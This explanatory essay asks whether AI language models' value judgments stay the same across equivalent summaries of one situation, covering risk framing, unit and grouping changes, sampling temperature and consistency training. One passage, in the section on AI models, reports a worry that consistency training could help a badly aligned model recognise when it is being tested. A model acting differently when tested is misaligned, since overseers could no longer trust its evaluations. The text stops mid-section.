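# Invariance of AI value judgments across different summaries of the same situation

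## What counts as the same situation summarized differently

Value judgments are invariant if they stay the same however someone summarizes the situation. A report can describe one vaccination campaign in terms of lives saved or deaths avoided, as a national total or an average per person, by the day or by the year, and readers can often calculate one version from another. Psychologists have known since at least the early 1980s that such changes sway people's choices. People now put similar choices to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and researchers have begun to check whether these models weigh lives, money and risk the same way whichever version they receive. Such a check means little unless the tester knows when two summaries describe the same situation, which depends on more than the text of the summaries.

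### One programme, eight summaries

Suppose a disease kills 200 people each year in a city of 1,000,000. The city can spend $20 million a year on a programme that would cut those deaths to 100. These facts make up the *state*, which is everything that matters to the decision, regardless of how anyone reports it. A *summary* reports the state through some choice of statistics, units, groupings and words. Here are eight summaries of this state.

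| Summary | Arithmetic | Missing if it stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths halved | 100 ÷ 200 | number of deaths, population, cost |
| Risk of death down from 0.02% to 0.01% | 200 and 100, each ÷ 1,000,000 | population, cost |
| One death prevented per 10,000 residents | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 | starting risk, population, cost |
| 100 lives saved | 200 − 100 | starting deaths, population, cost |
| Survival up from 99.98% to 99.99% | 100% minus each risk | population, cost |
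| $200,000 per life saved | $20 million ÷ 100 | number of lives, total cost, starting deaths, population |
| $20 per resident a year | $20 million ÷ 1,000,000 | population, everything about deaths |
| About 5.5 cents per resident a day | $20 ÷ 365 | population, everything about deaths |

"Survival" here means getting through the year without dying of this disease. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) sets out the standard medical names for several of the other figures. The relative risk reduction is one minus the ratio of the two risks, which is 50% for the city. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between the two risks, 0.01 percentage points. The number needed to treat is one divided by that difference, so the programme must cover 10,000 people for a year to prevent one death.

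Two summaries are *equivalent* when a reader can work out each from the other using only what the prompt (the text given to the judge) states and fixed conversions such as 365 days to the year. Only two pairs in the table are equivalent as they stand: the risk and survival figures, and the yearly and daily costs per resident. Rounding leaves a small gap in the second pair, because 5.5 cents a day comes to $20.075 a year rather than $20, which adds $75,000 to the bill across a million residents.

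If the prompt also states the population, the 200 deaths at the start and the total yearly cost, a reader can work out the whole state from any of the first six summaries. For example, "deaths halved" means half of 200, and dividing $20 million by "$200,000 per life saved" gives 100 lives. The two per-resident costs are still not enough, because a cost alone doesn't determine how many deaths are prevented. They are interchangeable with each other and with the total cost, so a tester can use any of the three to state the cost, as long as the prompt gives the benefit elsewhere.

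Without those extra facts the summaries are *partial*, meaning they leave out something a reader needs to recover the state. "Deaths halved" fits both a fall from 200 to 100 and a fall from two to one. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of death from 2% to 1%, so that doctors must treat 100 patients to prevent one death. The drug has the same relative risk reduction as the city programme, but its absolute reduction is a hundred times larger. Even for a single drug, the same relative reduction can produce different absolute reductions. Statins lower the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 20%. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, calculate that over ten years this is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points for a patient whose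 risk started at 1%, and 4 points for one whose risk started at 20%. Doctors would have to treat 500 of the low-risk patients to avert one event, compared with 25 of the high-risk patients.

Whether a summary is partial depends on the whole prompt, so the same sentence can be equivalent to another in one prompt and partial in a different one. If an experiment gives no baseline risk, a model that rates "deaths halved" above "one death prevented per 10,000 residents" hasn't broken invariance. It may have assumed a different starting risk for each summary, and those assumptions may have been reasonable.

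### Five kinds of change

The simplest change is to report the *complement*, counting the people the disease spares instead of the people it kills. In psychology's classic disease problem, for example, "200 of 600 people saved" and "400 of 600 people dead" describe the same programme. With counts and rates, readers who know the total can work out either figure exactly from the other. Ratios are harder to match up. Halving the city's deaths multiplies its survival rate by about 1.0001, and those two numbers seem to describe different programmes. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in real data on blood-pressure treatment, where treated patients at moderate risk had 0.6 times the stroke risk of untreated patients and 1.10 times their chance of avoiding a stroke.

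Changing the *unit* only rescales a number. A risk of 0.01% is one in 10,000 or 100 per million, and $20 million is two billion cents.

Changing the *reference point* changes what the reader compares the number with. "Deaths halved" compares the 100 prevented deaths with the 200 that would otherwise occur, while "100 lives saved" gives no comparison. Costs work the same way. If the city's health budget were $1 billion, the programme's $20 million cost would be 2% of it, but a reader told only "2%" would need to know the budget to work out the dollar amount. Medical statisticians have faced this choice since at least 1958, when Sheps asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in an article quoted by Colnet and colleagues, whether to count failures or successes and whether to compare them relatively or absolutely.

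The *statistic* can also change, from a total to a mean or a median. Totals and means can be converted into each other if the population is known, but medians can't be converted into either. Suppose the city raises the money by charging 400,000 property owners $50 each and everyone else nothing. The total is still $20 million and the mean $20 per resident, but the median resident pays nothing. A prompt that gives only the median omits nearly everything about the cost, and a prompt that gives only the mean omits who pays, which some judges will reasonably care about.

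Finally, summaries can differ in their *level of grouping or time span*: per resident, per district or for the city, by the day or by the decade. Dividing a yearly cost by 365 is harmless, and one hundred lives a year is likewise one life every 3.65 days on average. But stretching the programme to "1,000 lives over ten years" assumes that the disease would go on killing 200 people a year without the programme and 100 with it. Clinical trials have the same problem. In a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide that Zaitoon and colleagues discuss, 12.0% of patients on the drug and 13.8% on placebo had a major cardiovascular event over a median of about four years. The yearly rates were 3.1 and 3.7 events per 100 patients. Zaitoon and colleagues warn against converting the yearly difference of 0.6 directly into a number needed to treat, because a rate of events per patient-year isn't the same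 quantity as the share of patients who have had an event by a given date.

These kinds sometimes overlap ("$20 per resident" is both a mean and a change of grouping), and real summaries often mix them. Going from "100 lives saved for $20 million" to "risk halved for 5.5 cents a day" changes the reference point, the statistic, the unit and the time span all at once. If a judge's verdict differed between those two summaries, we couldn't tell which change caused the difference.

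Emphasis framing, a familiar kind of spin, falls outside all five. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which presents the same facts from different sides, from emphasis framing, which selects different facts that are equally true. If one leaflet dwells on the children the programme would save and another on the roads the city would leave unrepaired, their readers know different things, so they may judge differently without being inconsistent.

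### Value judgments and invariance

Calculating how many deaths the programme would prevent is arithmetic, but deciding whether the city should fund it requires a *value judgment*, a verdict on which outcome is better or on how much of one good is worth giving up for another. The second kind of verdict is a *tradeoff*, and it implies an *exchange rate*, the amount of one good that the judge treats as equal in value to a given amount of another. If a judge would pay at most $300,000 to save a life, the limit for this programme is $30 million in total, which is $30 per resident a year or about 8.2 cents per resident a day. A judge who names $30 million when asked about the city's budget and $100 when asked about each resident's yearly share has given two exchange rates for the same lives, $300,000 and $1 million per life.

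Write the judge as a function J, which takes a summary and returns a judgment. Let s be the state and let f(s) and g(s) be two equivalent summaries of it. *Invariance* is then

J(f(s)) = J(g(s)).

Numerical judgments are compared after converting them to the same unit, so $30 per resident and $30 million for a city of one million people count as equal. A single pair of summaries that clearly gets different judgments shows that a judge isn't invariant in general. Matching pairs, however many there are, support a claim of invariance only for the kinds of state and change tested.

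The idea comes from decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, state the principle that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They note that Kenneth Arrow had called it extensionality, and that theorists usually assume it without saying so. They treat two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them that way, which is a looser test than the arithmetic one above.

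A stricter test also requires that the two descriptions give a listener the same evidence relevant to the choice. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call this *information equivalence* and distinguish it from *logical equivalence*, where the truth of each description guarantees the truth of the other. For example, a college course with a 60% success rate has a 40% failure rate, but a speaker who mentions failures may be hinting that the course does worse than most (*The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*). Arithmetic equivalence is the easiest of these standards to check. Whether a sensible judge should always follow it is disputed, and the answer bears on why anyone would ask for invariance at all.

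### When the judge is a language model

For a language model, J is less tidy than the notation suggests, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, describe the usual construction. Developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that people wrote, and often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of output they want. When a prompt arrives, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one. It then repeats the process with the new token added. The draw is called *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous it is, by a formula that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives as

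P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Say that "yes" and "no" are the only live answers to "Should the city fund this?", with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes roughly 69 to 31, and at 2 roughly 55 to 45. As the temperature falls to zero the answer is "yes" every time, at least in theory.

In practice, even the scores vary for the same prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* attributes this to how companies serve their models. They process many users' requests together, in batches that affect one another, and may send successive requests to different chips. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned fluctuating probabilities over two weeks for the single-letter prompt "x".

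Developers train a *reasoning model* to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares systems with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. The reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. In the city example, a reasoning model could in principle convert "one death prevented per 10,000 residents" into 100 lives before judging the programme, but it may not do so, and the converted figure may not determine its verdict.

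Since answers vary from run to run, J(f(s)) is best read as a distribution of answers, and invariance as two equivalent summaries producing the same distribution. Invariance is therefore different from *repeat variation*, which is how often a model's answer changes when the identical prompt runs again. If a model outputs "fund" in 70% of runs under both "100 lives saved" and "deaths down from 200 to 100", its answers vary between runs but its judgment is invariant. A model that always outputs "fund" for one summary and never for the other has no repeat variation, but its judgment depends entirely on the wording.

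*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates variation between runs from sensitivity to rewording when testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. To measure consistency, it runs each task several times and computes (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. To measure robustness to rewording, it divides the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. This second measure doesn't carry over neatly to value judgments. An agent could fail ten tasks it had passed under the original wording, pass ten it had failed, and still get a perfect score. The measure also requires an answer key, and there isn't one for a question like "should the city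 fund this?"

Rabanser and colleagues also leave value alignment out of their study, and agreement with human values is indeed a separate question from invariance. A judge that refused to spend more than a dollar to save a life, however the situation was summarized, would be perfectly invariant, but hardly anyone would want it to make public health decisions.

Correctness is a separate question from invariance. A model may misread 0.01% as one in a thousand, in which case its verdict shifts because it has the facts wrong, though its values may be steady. For the value judgment itself, McKenzie and colleagues draw on a distinction between coherence, whether choices fit with one another, and correspondence, whether they lead to good results in the world. If exactly one verdict on the city programme is right, a model that gives opposite verdicts under two equivalent summaries must be wrong at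 least once, but a model that gives the same verdict both times could still be wrong both times.

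## Why invariance is asked for, and when it should not be

An invariant judge can still be wrong every time, so invariance needs its own justification. Decision theorists have offered two arguments for it, one from logic and one from the money an inconsistent judge could lose. AI researchers add that models take their instructions from whoever writes the prompt. These arguments apply most clearly to equivalent summaries, but even then a change of wording can sometimes give a sensible judge a reason to change its judgment.

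### The principle in decision theory

The economist Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, calls invariance *extensionality*, a term he took from logic. His example is a shopper with income m who faces prices p and can afford any basket of goods x for which p·x ≤ m. If all prices and the shopper's income double, the condition becomes 2p·x ≤ 2m, which allows the same baskets. Economists treat it as an axiom that the shopper will then buy the same things, even though all the numbers describing the shopper's situation have changed, just as they would if someone quoted the amounts in half-dollars.

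Arrow doubted that people behave this way. He observed that companies often have some choice about how, and especially when, to report gains and losses. These choices don't affect what a company is worth, yet managers worry about their effect on the share price. When the United States made its depreciation allowances more generous, companies could claim the tax benefit only by reporting lower profits. The change left them better off, but some were unhappy with it.

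In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman ranked invariance against the theory's other assumptions. Many theorists had given up cancellation, the rule that an agent should ignore any outcome that two options share. Some had given up transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Theorists generally kept invariance and dominance, the rule that an agent should take an option that is better in some circumstances and worse in none. Tversky and Kahneman thought that any theory of how people should choose must include both, but that people's actual choices violated both.

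One defence of invariance is that people want to obey it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who discovered their own conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that they gave only anecdotes. In 1993, Frisch asked people who had shown a framing effect whether the two versions should be treated the same. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues had participants rate ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", then read one argument for invariance and one against it. Only 2% changed their ratings. Participants also rated how reasonable it is to rate the two descriptions differently, and the average rose from 4.7 to 5.4 on an 11-point scale, slightly away from invariance. The wording of the arguments may have affected the results, but the results still make it hard to defend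 invariance on the grounds that people would endorse it after reflection.

### Losing money to a change of wording

The argument from money doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement. Suppose the city from the previous section lets a judge buy and sell contracts for the disease programme, and every prompt includes the population and the current number of deaths. The judge values the programme at $25 million under the description "100 lives saved" and at $10 million under the description "risk of death down from 0.02% to 0.01%".

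A contractor describes the programme in terms of lives saved and offers to run it for $24 million. The judge accepts because, under this description, it values the programme at $25 million. Before work begins, the contractor describes the programme in terms of risk and offers $11 million to be released from the contract. The judge accepts again because, under this description, it values the programme at only $10 million. The city has lost $13 million and still has no programme, and the contractor can repeat both trades.

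This is a version of the *money pump*, which Tversky and Kahneman describe as a common argument for transitivity. In their version, someone with circular preferences pays for a series of exchanges and ends up with the original option. A framing effect can produce the same result in only two exchanges.

The argument works only if the judge is willing to both buy and sell at its own valuations. The contractor must be free to choose the summary that goes with each offer, and the judge must not connect the second offer with the first. The gap between the valuations must be larger than the cost of trading. The judge must also receive no news between the two offers, because a judge that learned the vaccine had failed a trial might sensibly cut its valuation from $25 million to $10 million and take the loss.

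Arrow thought that real markets often fail to punish irrational behaviour. Economists usually reply to evidence of irrationality that rational traders would take the irrational traders' money. He answered that some of the necessary trades aren't available and others take too long to pay off. For example, investors who look only at current profits will undervalue a company that spends heavily on research, but a shrewder investor who buys the shares can't profit until the research succeeds. Likewise, there may never be a contractor who can exploit the city's judge, but the judge would still do harm by rejecting good programmes because of their wording.

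A judge can also lose money when nobody is trying to take it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters presented the options already combined, everyone chose the better pair. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices like these are errors in combination, but they doubt that many real decisions look like this and note that the experimenters had tuned the amounts precisely.

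A deeper objection is that a rational judge need not have an exact price for everything. Expected utility theory assumes *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the judge either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. But a sensible person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no more precise figure in mind. Similarly, a judge may think the city programme is worth between $10 million and $25 million. If the judge answers $25 million under one wording and $10 million under another, neither answer conflicts with the judge's values.

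That seems right for a single answer, but the two trades together still cost the city $13 million. A judge with imprecise values can protect itself by buying only below $10 million and selling only above $25 million. It can also stick to whatever figure it gave first, a habit psychologists call *coherent arbitrariness*. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this habit protects people from the more harmful kinds of inconsistency. It would give less protection to a language model that has no record of its earlier answers, because the contractor could start a new conversation.

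### Why it matters more for AI models

Many language models give advice, nearly always in response to a prompt someone else wrote. Suppose a city's health department wants to fund a safety programme and its treasury doesn't. If a model recommends funding when the prompt says "100 lives saved" but recommends against it when the same benefit is stated as a reduction in risk, then whichever office writes the prompt can determine the recommendation. Fact-checking wouldn't reveal the problem, because every number in both prompts is true. And if hundreds of cities consult the same model, a wording that gets the desired recommendation in one will probably get it in the others.

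Framing effects also make models harder to test. A safety team might check a model's tradeoffs using prompts about lives saved, and a hospital might then use the model on spreadsheets of cost per patient. The tests would predict the model's behaviour in the hospital only if its judgments carried over from one format to the other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that changes in prompt format alone can drastically alter evaluation results.

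The way a system represents the world internally can change too. In 2011 Peter de Blanc used the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent whose goals are defined in terms of one model of the world adopts a better model. An agent told to minimize a "deaths" column in a table has to decide what that goal means once it models individual people and infections. Something like invariance seems desirable here, since we don't want the agent to care less about the same deaths because it represents them differently. But the new model will usually contain distinctions the old one lacked, and some of those may be good reasons to judge differently.

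Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Current methods mostly score each answer by itself, so they can't penalize a fault that shows up only when two answers are compared. They propose a function φ that scores a group of prompts and answers together. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers stand in the required relation and −1 if they don't. For the city, two equivalent summaries would have to get the same verdict. This approach is attractive for value judgments because a developer can check whether two verdicts match without knowing which is right.

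The simple version of φ has a flaw when answers vary from run to run. Let p and q be the probabilities that a model answers "fund" under the two summaries. If φ compares one answer drawn under each, its average is

E[φ] = −[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

A model that answers "fund" 70% of the time under both summaries has no framing effect and scores −0.42. One that answers "fund" 95% of the time under one summary and 75% under the other has a framing effect of 20 points, but it scores better, at about −0.28, because it favors one answer more strongly overall. To reward invariance itself, developers would need to compare the two distributions of answers. When they discuss bias, Pres and colleagues do aim for a model's distribution of responses to stay about the same when only the user's background changes.

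They also discuss how such training could go wrong. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving bland answers to everything, so they recommend rewarding helpfulness too. Consistency could make a model rigid in tasks that call for sensitivity to context. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might also lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help a badly aligned model recognize when someone is testing it. They don't think these objections are decisive. They aren't asking for perfect consistency, and they would let answers differ between users who have declared different values, so developers must still decide which differences between prompts should count.

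In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that fully coherent preferences are the right goal. They argue that a rational agent needn't maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. People hold some values they can't trade off at any fixed rate, and often work out their preferences only when they face a decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a particular job, under standards the people affected have agreed on.

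This is a good argument against demanding that a model put one dollar value on a life across medicine, road safety and war. It is a weaker argument against invariance within a single job. A city might reasonably want its health adviser and its transport adviser to put different dollar values on a life, but it's hard to imagine a standard for health advisers under which a life is worth more when someone quotes the cost by the day.

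### When the wording carries information

Sher and McKenzie (2006) introduced the stricter standard of information equivalence in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They count a framing effect as irrational only if the two frames meet this standard. In one of their experiments, which McKenzie and colleagues recount, participants read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive, then described its record to a manager. They were more likely to report the number of successes if the team was impressive. Earlier research had found that people gave a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. The experiment suggests that those people were responding to a real clue about how good the team was.

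In a 2017 experiment that McKenzie and colleagues also describe, Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are enough to produce the effect. People valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made" than after reading "missed". A third group saw the player's hits and misses together, along with one of those guesses. Their valuations showed a similar difference depending on which guess they saw, although the player's record itself was not framed either way. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to guess.

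If leaked information causes framing effects, the effects should shrink when listeners have less reason to trust the speaker. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested this in six experiments with 1,211 people. Putting the speaker and listener in competition consistently reduced the effect. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced it only sometimes, so either people kept inferring information from words the speaker hadn't freely chosen, or part of the effect has another cause.

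A reader can correctly infer what a sentence implies even when the implication is false. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some versions said that girls do as well as boys, which implicitly makes boys the standard, and readers of those versions were more likely to say that boys have more natural skill. The readers who were best at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to be swayed. A model that is good at inferring what a writer implies could pick up the writer's prejudices in the same way.

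There is a direct way to separate leaked information from bias, which is to tell the judge that the wording was picked at random. Suppose officials describe programmes in terms of deaths 80% of the time when the programme is worse than the alternatives, and 40% of the time when it is better. A judge that initially thinks the two cases equally likely should, on seeing the deaths wording, raise the probability that the programme is worse to

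(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The judge would then be right to value the programme less. But if it knows that a coin flip determined the wording, the deaths wording is equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at one half. If the judge understood and believed what it was told about the coin, any remaining gap between its valuations is bias. Randomizing the wording without telling the judge isn't enough, because it may still assume that somebody chose the wording for a reason.

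Leakage also has limits as an explanation of framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established it as the cause in the classic disease problem. The sure option and the gamble are worded the same way there, so it isn't clear how the wording could imply that one is better.

### "At least 200"

The disease problem has a different weakness. The choice is between a programme that is certain to save 200 of the 600 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that readers take the numbers in the sure option as minimums. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, a reader might expect about 250 survivors, which beats the gamble's average of 200. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the reader might expect 450 deaths and 150 survivors, which is worse than the gamble's average. Someone who chose the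 sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second would then be maximizing expected lives saved both times. Mandel predicted that adding "exactly" would eliminate the effect, as the research blog Data Colada explains.

Incomplete descriptions seem to account for much of the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested several problems of this kind on 1,697 American adults. With the usual wording, the share who gambled was about 24 percentage points higher in the loss version. When both versions stated what would happen to everyone, the gap was about 10 points, which was still statistically significant. McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading isn't plausible for bets with stated sums of money, where framing effects also occur. Mandel's point is therefore mainly a reason to write complete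 prompts. A prompt that says "200 of the 600 will live and the other 400 will die" leaves little room for reading "200" as "at least 200."

### Frames that bring out different reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects in *Frame It Again* (2020), and McKenzie and colleagues summarize his view. People often have two conflicting sets of values and no settled rule for choosing between them. Sartre described a student torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying at home to support his mother. Describing the student's decision as a question of patriotism brings out different reasons than describing it as a question of family, and both sets of reasons are real. Bermúdez argues that a rational person can look at a problem through several frames and think critically about where they differ, and that some framing effects may reflect this ability.

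The city programme could involve a similar conflict. "100 lives saved" brings to mind the duty to rescue people, while "$20 per resident" may prompt someone to ask whether poor households can afford the charge. Both considerations are present whichever summary the judge receives. A judge with the flexibility Bermúdez describes would think of the households even when the prompt mentioned only lives. A model that simply follows the given frame shows no such flexibility, and its reasons will be those the prompt's author preferred. If the conflict can't be resolved, the model could report that, and invariance would then require it to do so under both summaries. Bermúdez himself applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and doesn't use it to explain the disease problem.

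### What partial summaries may change

Partial summaries needn't get the same judgment. Suppose the judge knows that the programme would halve deaths from the disease, but thinks it equally likely that the disease kills 200 people a year in the city or 20. It values each life saved at $300,000. If told "100 lives saved", the judge should value the programme at $30 million, and if told "10 lives saved", at $3 million. If told "deaths halved", the judge learns nothing new and should value the programme at the average of the two, $16.5 million.

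There is still a constraint on how they fit together. Let U(s) be the value of the programme in state s, and let m be the report that the judge receives. After reading m, the judge should value the programme at

E[U | m] = Σₛ P(s | m) U(s).

Now average this over all the reports that the judge might have received, weighted by how likely each one was:

Σₘ P(m) E[U | m] = Σₘ Σₛ P(m) P(s | m) U(s) = Σₛ P(s) U(s) = E[U].

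The middle step works because P(m) P(s | m) is the probability that state s and report m occur together, and summing over all reports gives the probability of s. For the city, half of $30 million plus half of $3 million is $16.5 million, which matches the valuation under "deaths halved". The average valuation has to be the same whatever format the reports come in.

A judge that valued the programme at $25 million under "deaths halved", but otherwise gave the figures above, would break this condition. The contractor could exploit it with a version of the same trick, by selling it the programme for $24 million, publishing the number of deaths, and then buying the programme back at the judge's new valuation. By the judge's own probabilities, the buyback would cost $16.5 million on average, giving the contractor an expected profit of $7.5 million.

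The condition is weaker than invariance. A judge that valued the programme at $33 million after "100 lives saved" and at nothing after "10 lives saved" would overreact both times but still satisfy the condition, because its average valuation would be $16.5 million. The condition also needn't hold for yes-or-no verdicts. If the programme costs $20 million, a sensible judge told only "deaths halved" will always reject it, because it values the programme at $16.5 million. When told the number of lives, the same judge will fund it half the time. An experimenter who compared only the approval rates, 0% and 50%, would mistake these sensible decisions for a large framing effect.

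The same rule applies to leaked information. In the example of the officials who favour the deaths wording for worse programmes, that wording raised the probability of a worse programme from one half to two-thirds. They use the lives-saved wording for 20% of worse programmes and 60% of better ones, so the judge should lower the probability to one quarter on seeing it. If a better programme is worth $30 million and a worse one $15 million, the valuations are $20 million after the deaths wording and $26.25 million after the other. The deaths wording is used 60% of the time, so the average is $22.5 million, the same as the judge's valuation before reading anything. A judge that lowers its valuation after one wording because of what it implies about the programme therefore has to raise it after the other.

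## The mathematics of changing units and grouping

Some formulas for combining several values into one give results that depend on the units or groups used, whether a person or a language model applies them. A judge using such a formula could draw every correct inference from a prompt's wording and still reverse its ranking when the units change. Better reasoning won't remove this dependence. Someone has to choose a different formula or decide that one unit or grouping is the right one.

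### Averaging ratios

Suppose a city compares two programmes by their scores on health and education. Programme X scores 1 on health and 10 on education, and programme Y scores 10 on health and 1 on education. Health and education are measured in different units, so an analyst divides each score by X's score in the same category and averages the results. X gets 1 in both categories, for an average of 1. Y gets 10 on health and 0.1 on education, for an average of 5.05, so Y looks about five times better. But if the analyst had divided by Y's scores instead, Y would have averaged 1 and X 5.05.

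*Choosing the Right Mean*, teaching material on computer performance, gets the same figures from the running times of two programs on two computers. The reversal happens because the choice of reference also sets how much each goal counts. If h and e are a programme's health and education scores, dividing by X's scores makes the average (h/1 + e/10)/2, so one point of health counts as much as ten points of education. Dividing by Y's scores makes it (h/10 + e/1)/2, so one point of education counts as much as ten points of health. The analyst meant only to standardize the units, but switching the reference from X to Y changed the relative value of the two goals by a factor of 100.

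The problem is general. Let r be Y's score divided by X's on each goal. For any positive ratios,

mean(r) × mean(1/r) ≥ 1,

with equality only if all the ratios are the same. A consistent comparison would need the product to be exactly 1, so that if Y were twice as good as X, X would be half as good as Y. Averaging ratios therefore flatters whichever programme isn't the reference.

*How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends the geometric mean for averaging such ratios. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the choice of reference cancels out, and X and Y tie whichever of them the analyst divides by.

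This consistency has drawbacks, for example when the scores are lives saved in two districts. A programme that saves 1 person in the north and 100 in the south has a geometric mean of 10. Saving one more person in the north would raise the mean to about 14.1, as would saving another 100 in the south. As the northern figure approaches zero, the value of a northern life relative to a southern one grows without limit. At zero the southern lives stop counting, so a programme that saves 1,000 people in the south and nobody in the north scores the same as one that saves nobody.

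Lives saved share a unit, so the analyst could have added them. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, made this argument about computers, where the common unit is time. In the teaching example, one computer takes 1 second on the first program and 1,000 on the second, and the other takes 10 and 100. The geometric mean rates them equal, although the first computer needs 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and the second needs 110. Smith called the geometric mean "consistently wrong" and advised adding the times first and scaling afterwards. This works for seconds and lives, but health and education scores can't be added until someone sets an exchange rate between them.

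Ratios can reverse a comparison even when nobody averages them. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, imagine an exposure that raises a risk from 70% to 90% among men and from 20% to 30% among women. The risk is 1.29 times as high for exposed men and 1.50 times as high for exposed women, so women seem worse affected. But the share of people who avoid the outcome falls to a third of its former level among men and only to seven-eighths among women, so by this measure men seem worse affected. Shannin and Brumback calculate that the two comparisons conflict this way one time in six when the four risks are random numbers between 0 and 1. A judge that sends help to the group with the larger relative effect would then help different people depending on which outcome the report counted. The difference in percentage points doesn't have this problem,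 and neither does the odds ratio, which compares odds instead of probabilities.

Ratios can still be useful. A doctor who wants to apply a result to new patients needs a measure that stays the same from group to group, and *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2022) argues that the right one depends on how the treatment works. Suppose penicillin causes a severe allergic reaction in 1% of people, whatever their other risks. In a group with a background risk of 1%, the risk roughly doubles, to 1.99%. In a group with a background risk of 10%, it rises to 10.9%, only 1.09 times as high. But in both groups the share who escape a reaction is multiplied by 0.99. If a treatment instead prevents harm in a fixed share of people, the ratio of the risk of harm with treatment to the risk without it stays the same. Both results assume that the treatment never has the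 opposite effect on anyone and that susceptibility to it is unrelated to background risk.

### Rescaling welfare

Welfare has no natural unit, so economists have had to ask which changes of scale a ranking should ignore. Let Wᵢ(x) be a number representing person i's welfare under outcome x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a framework that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970. Anyone using it first specifies which changes to the numbers only replace one acceptable scale with another, like converting centimetres to inches. The ranking of outcomes must then stay the same under any such change.

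Suppose each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so that aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ is as good a measure as Wᵢ, for any positive aᵢ and any bᵢ. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds. With at least two people and at least three outcomes, no rule for ranking outcomes meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of welfare numbers.
- Its rankings are complete and transitive.
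- It ranks x above y if everyone is better off under x.
- Its ranking of x against y depends only on people's welfare under x and y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

A simpler result shows the source of the problem. It assumes that the ranking depends only on the welfare numbers and is anonymous, meaning that swapping two people's welfare levels makes the outcome neither better nor worse. It keeps the conditions about completeness, transitivity and everyone being better off.

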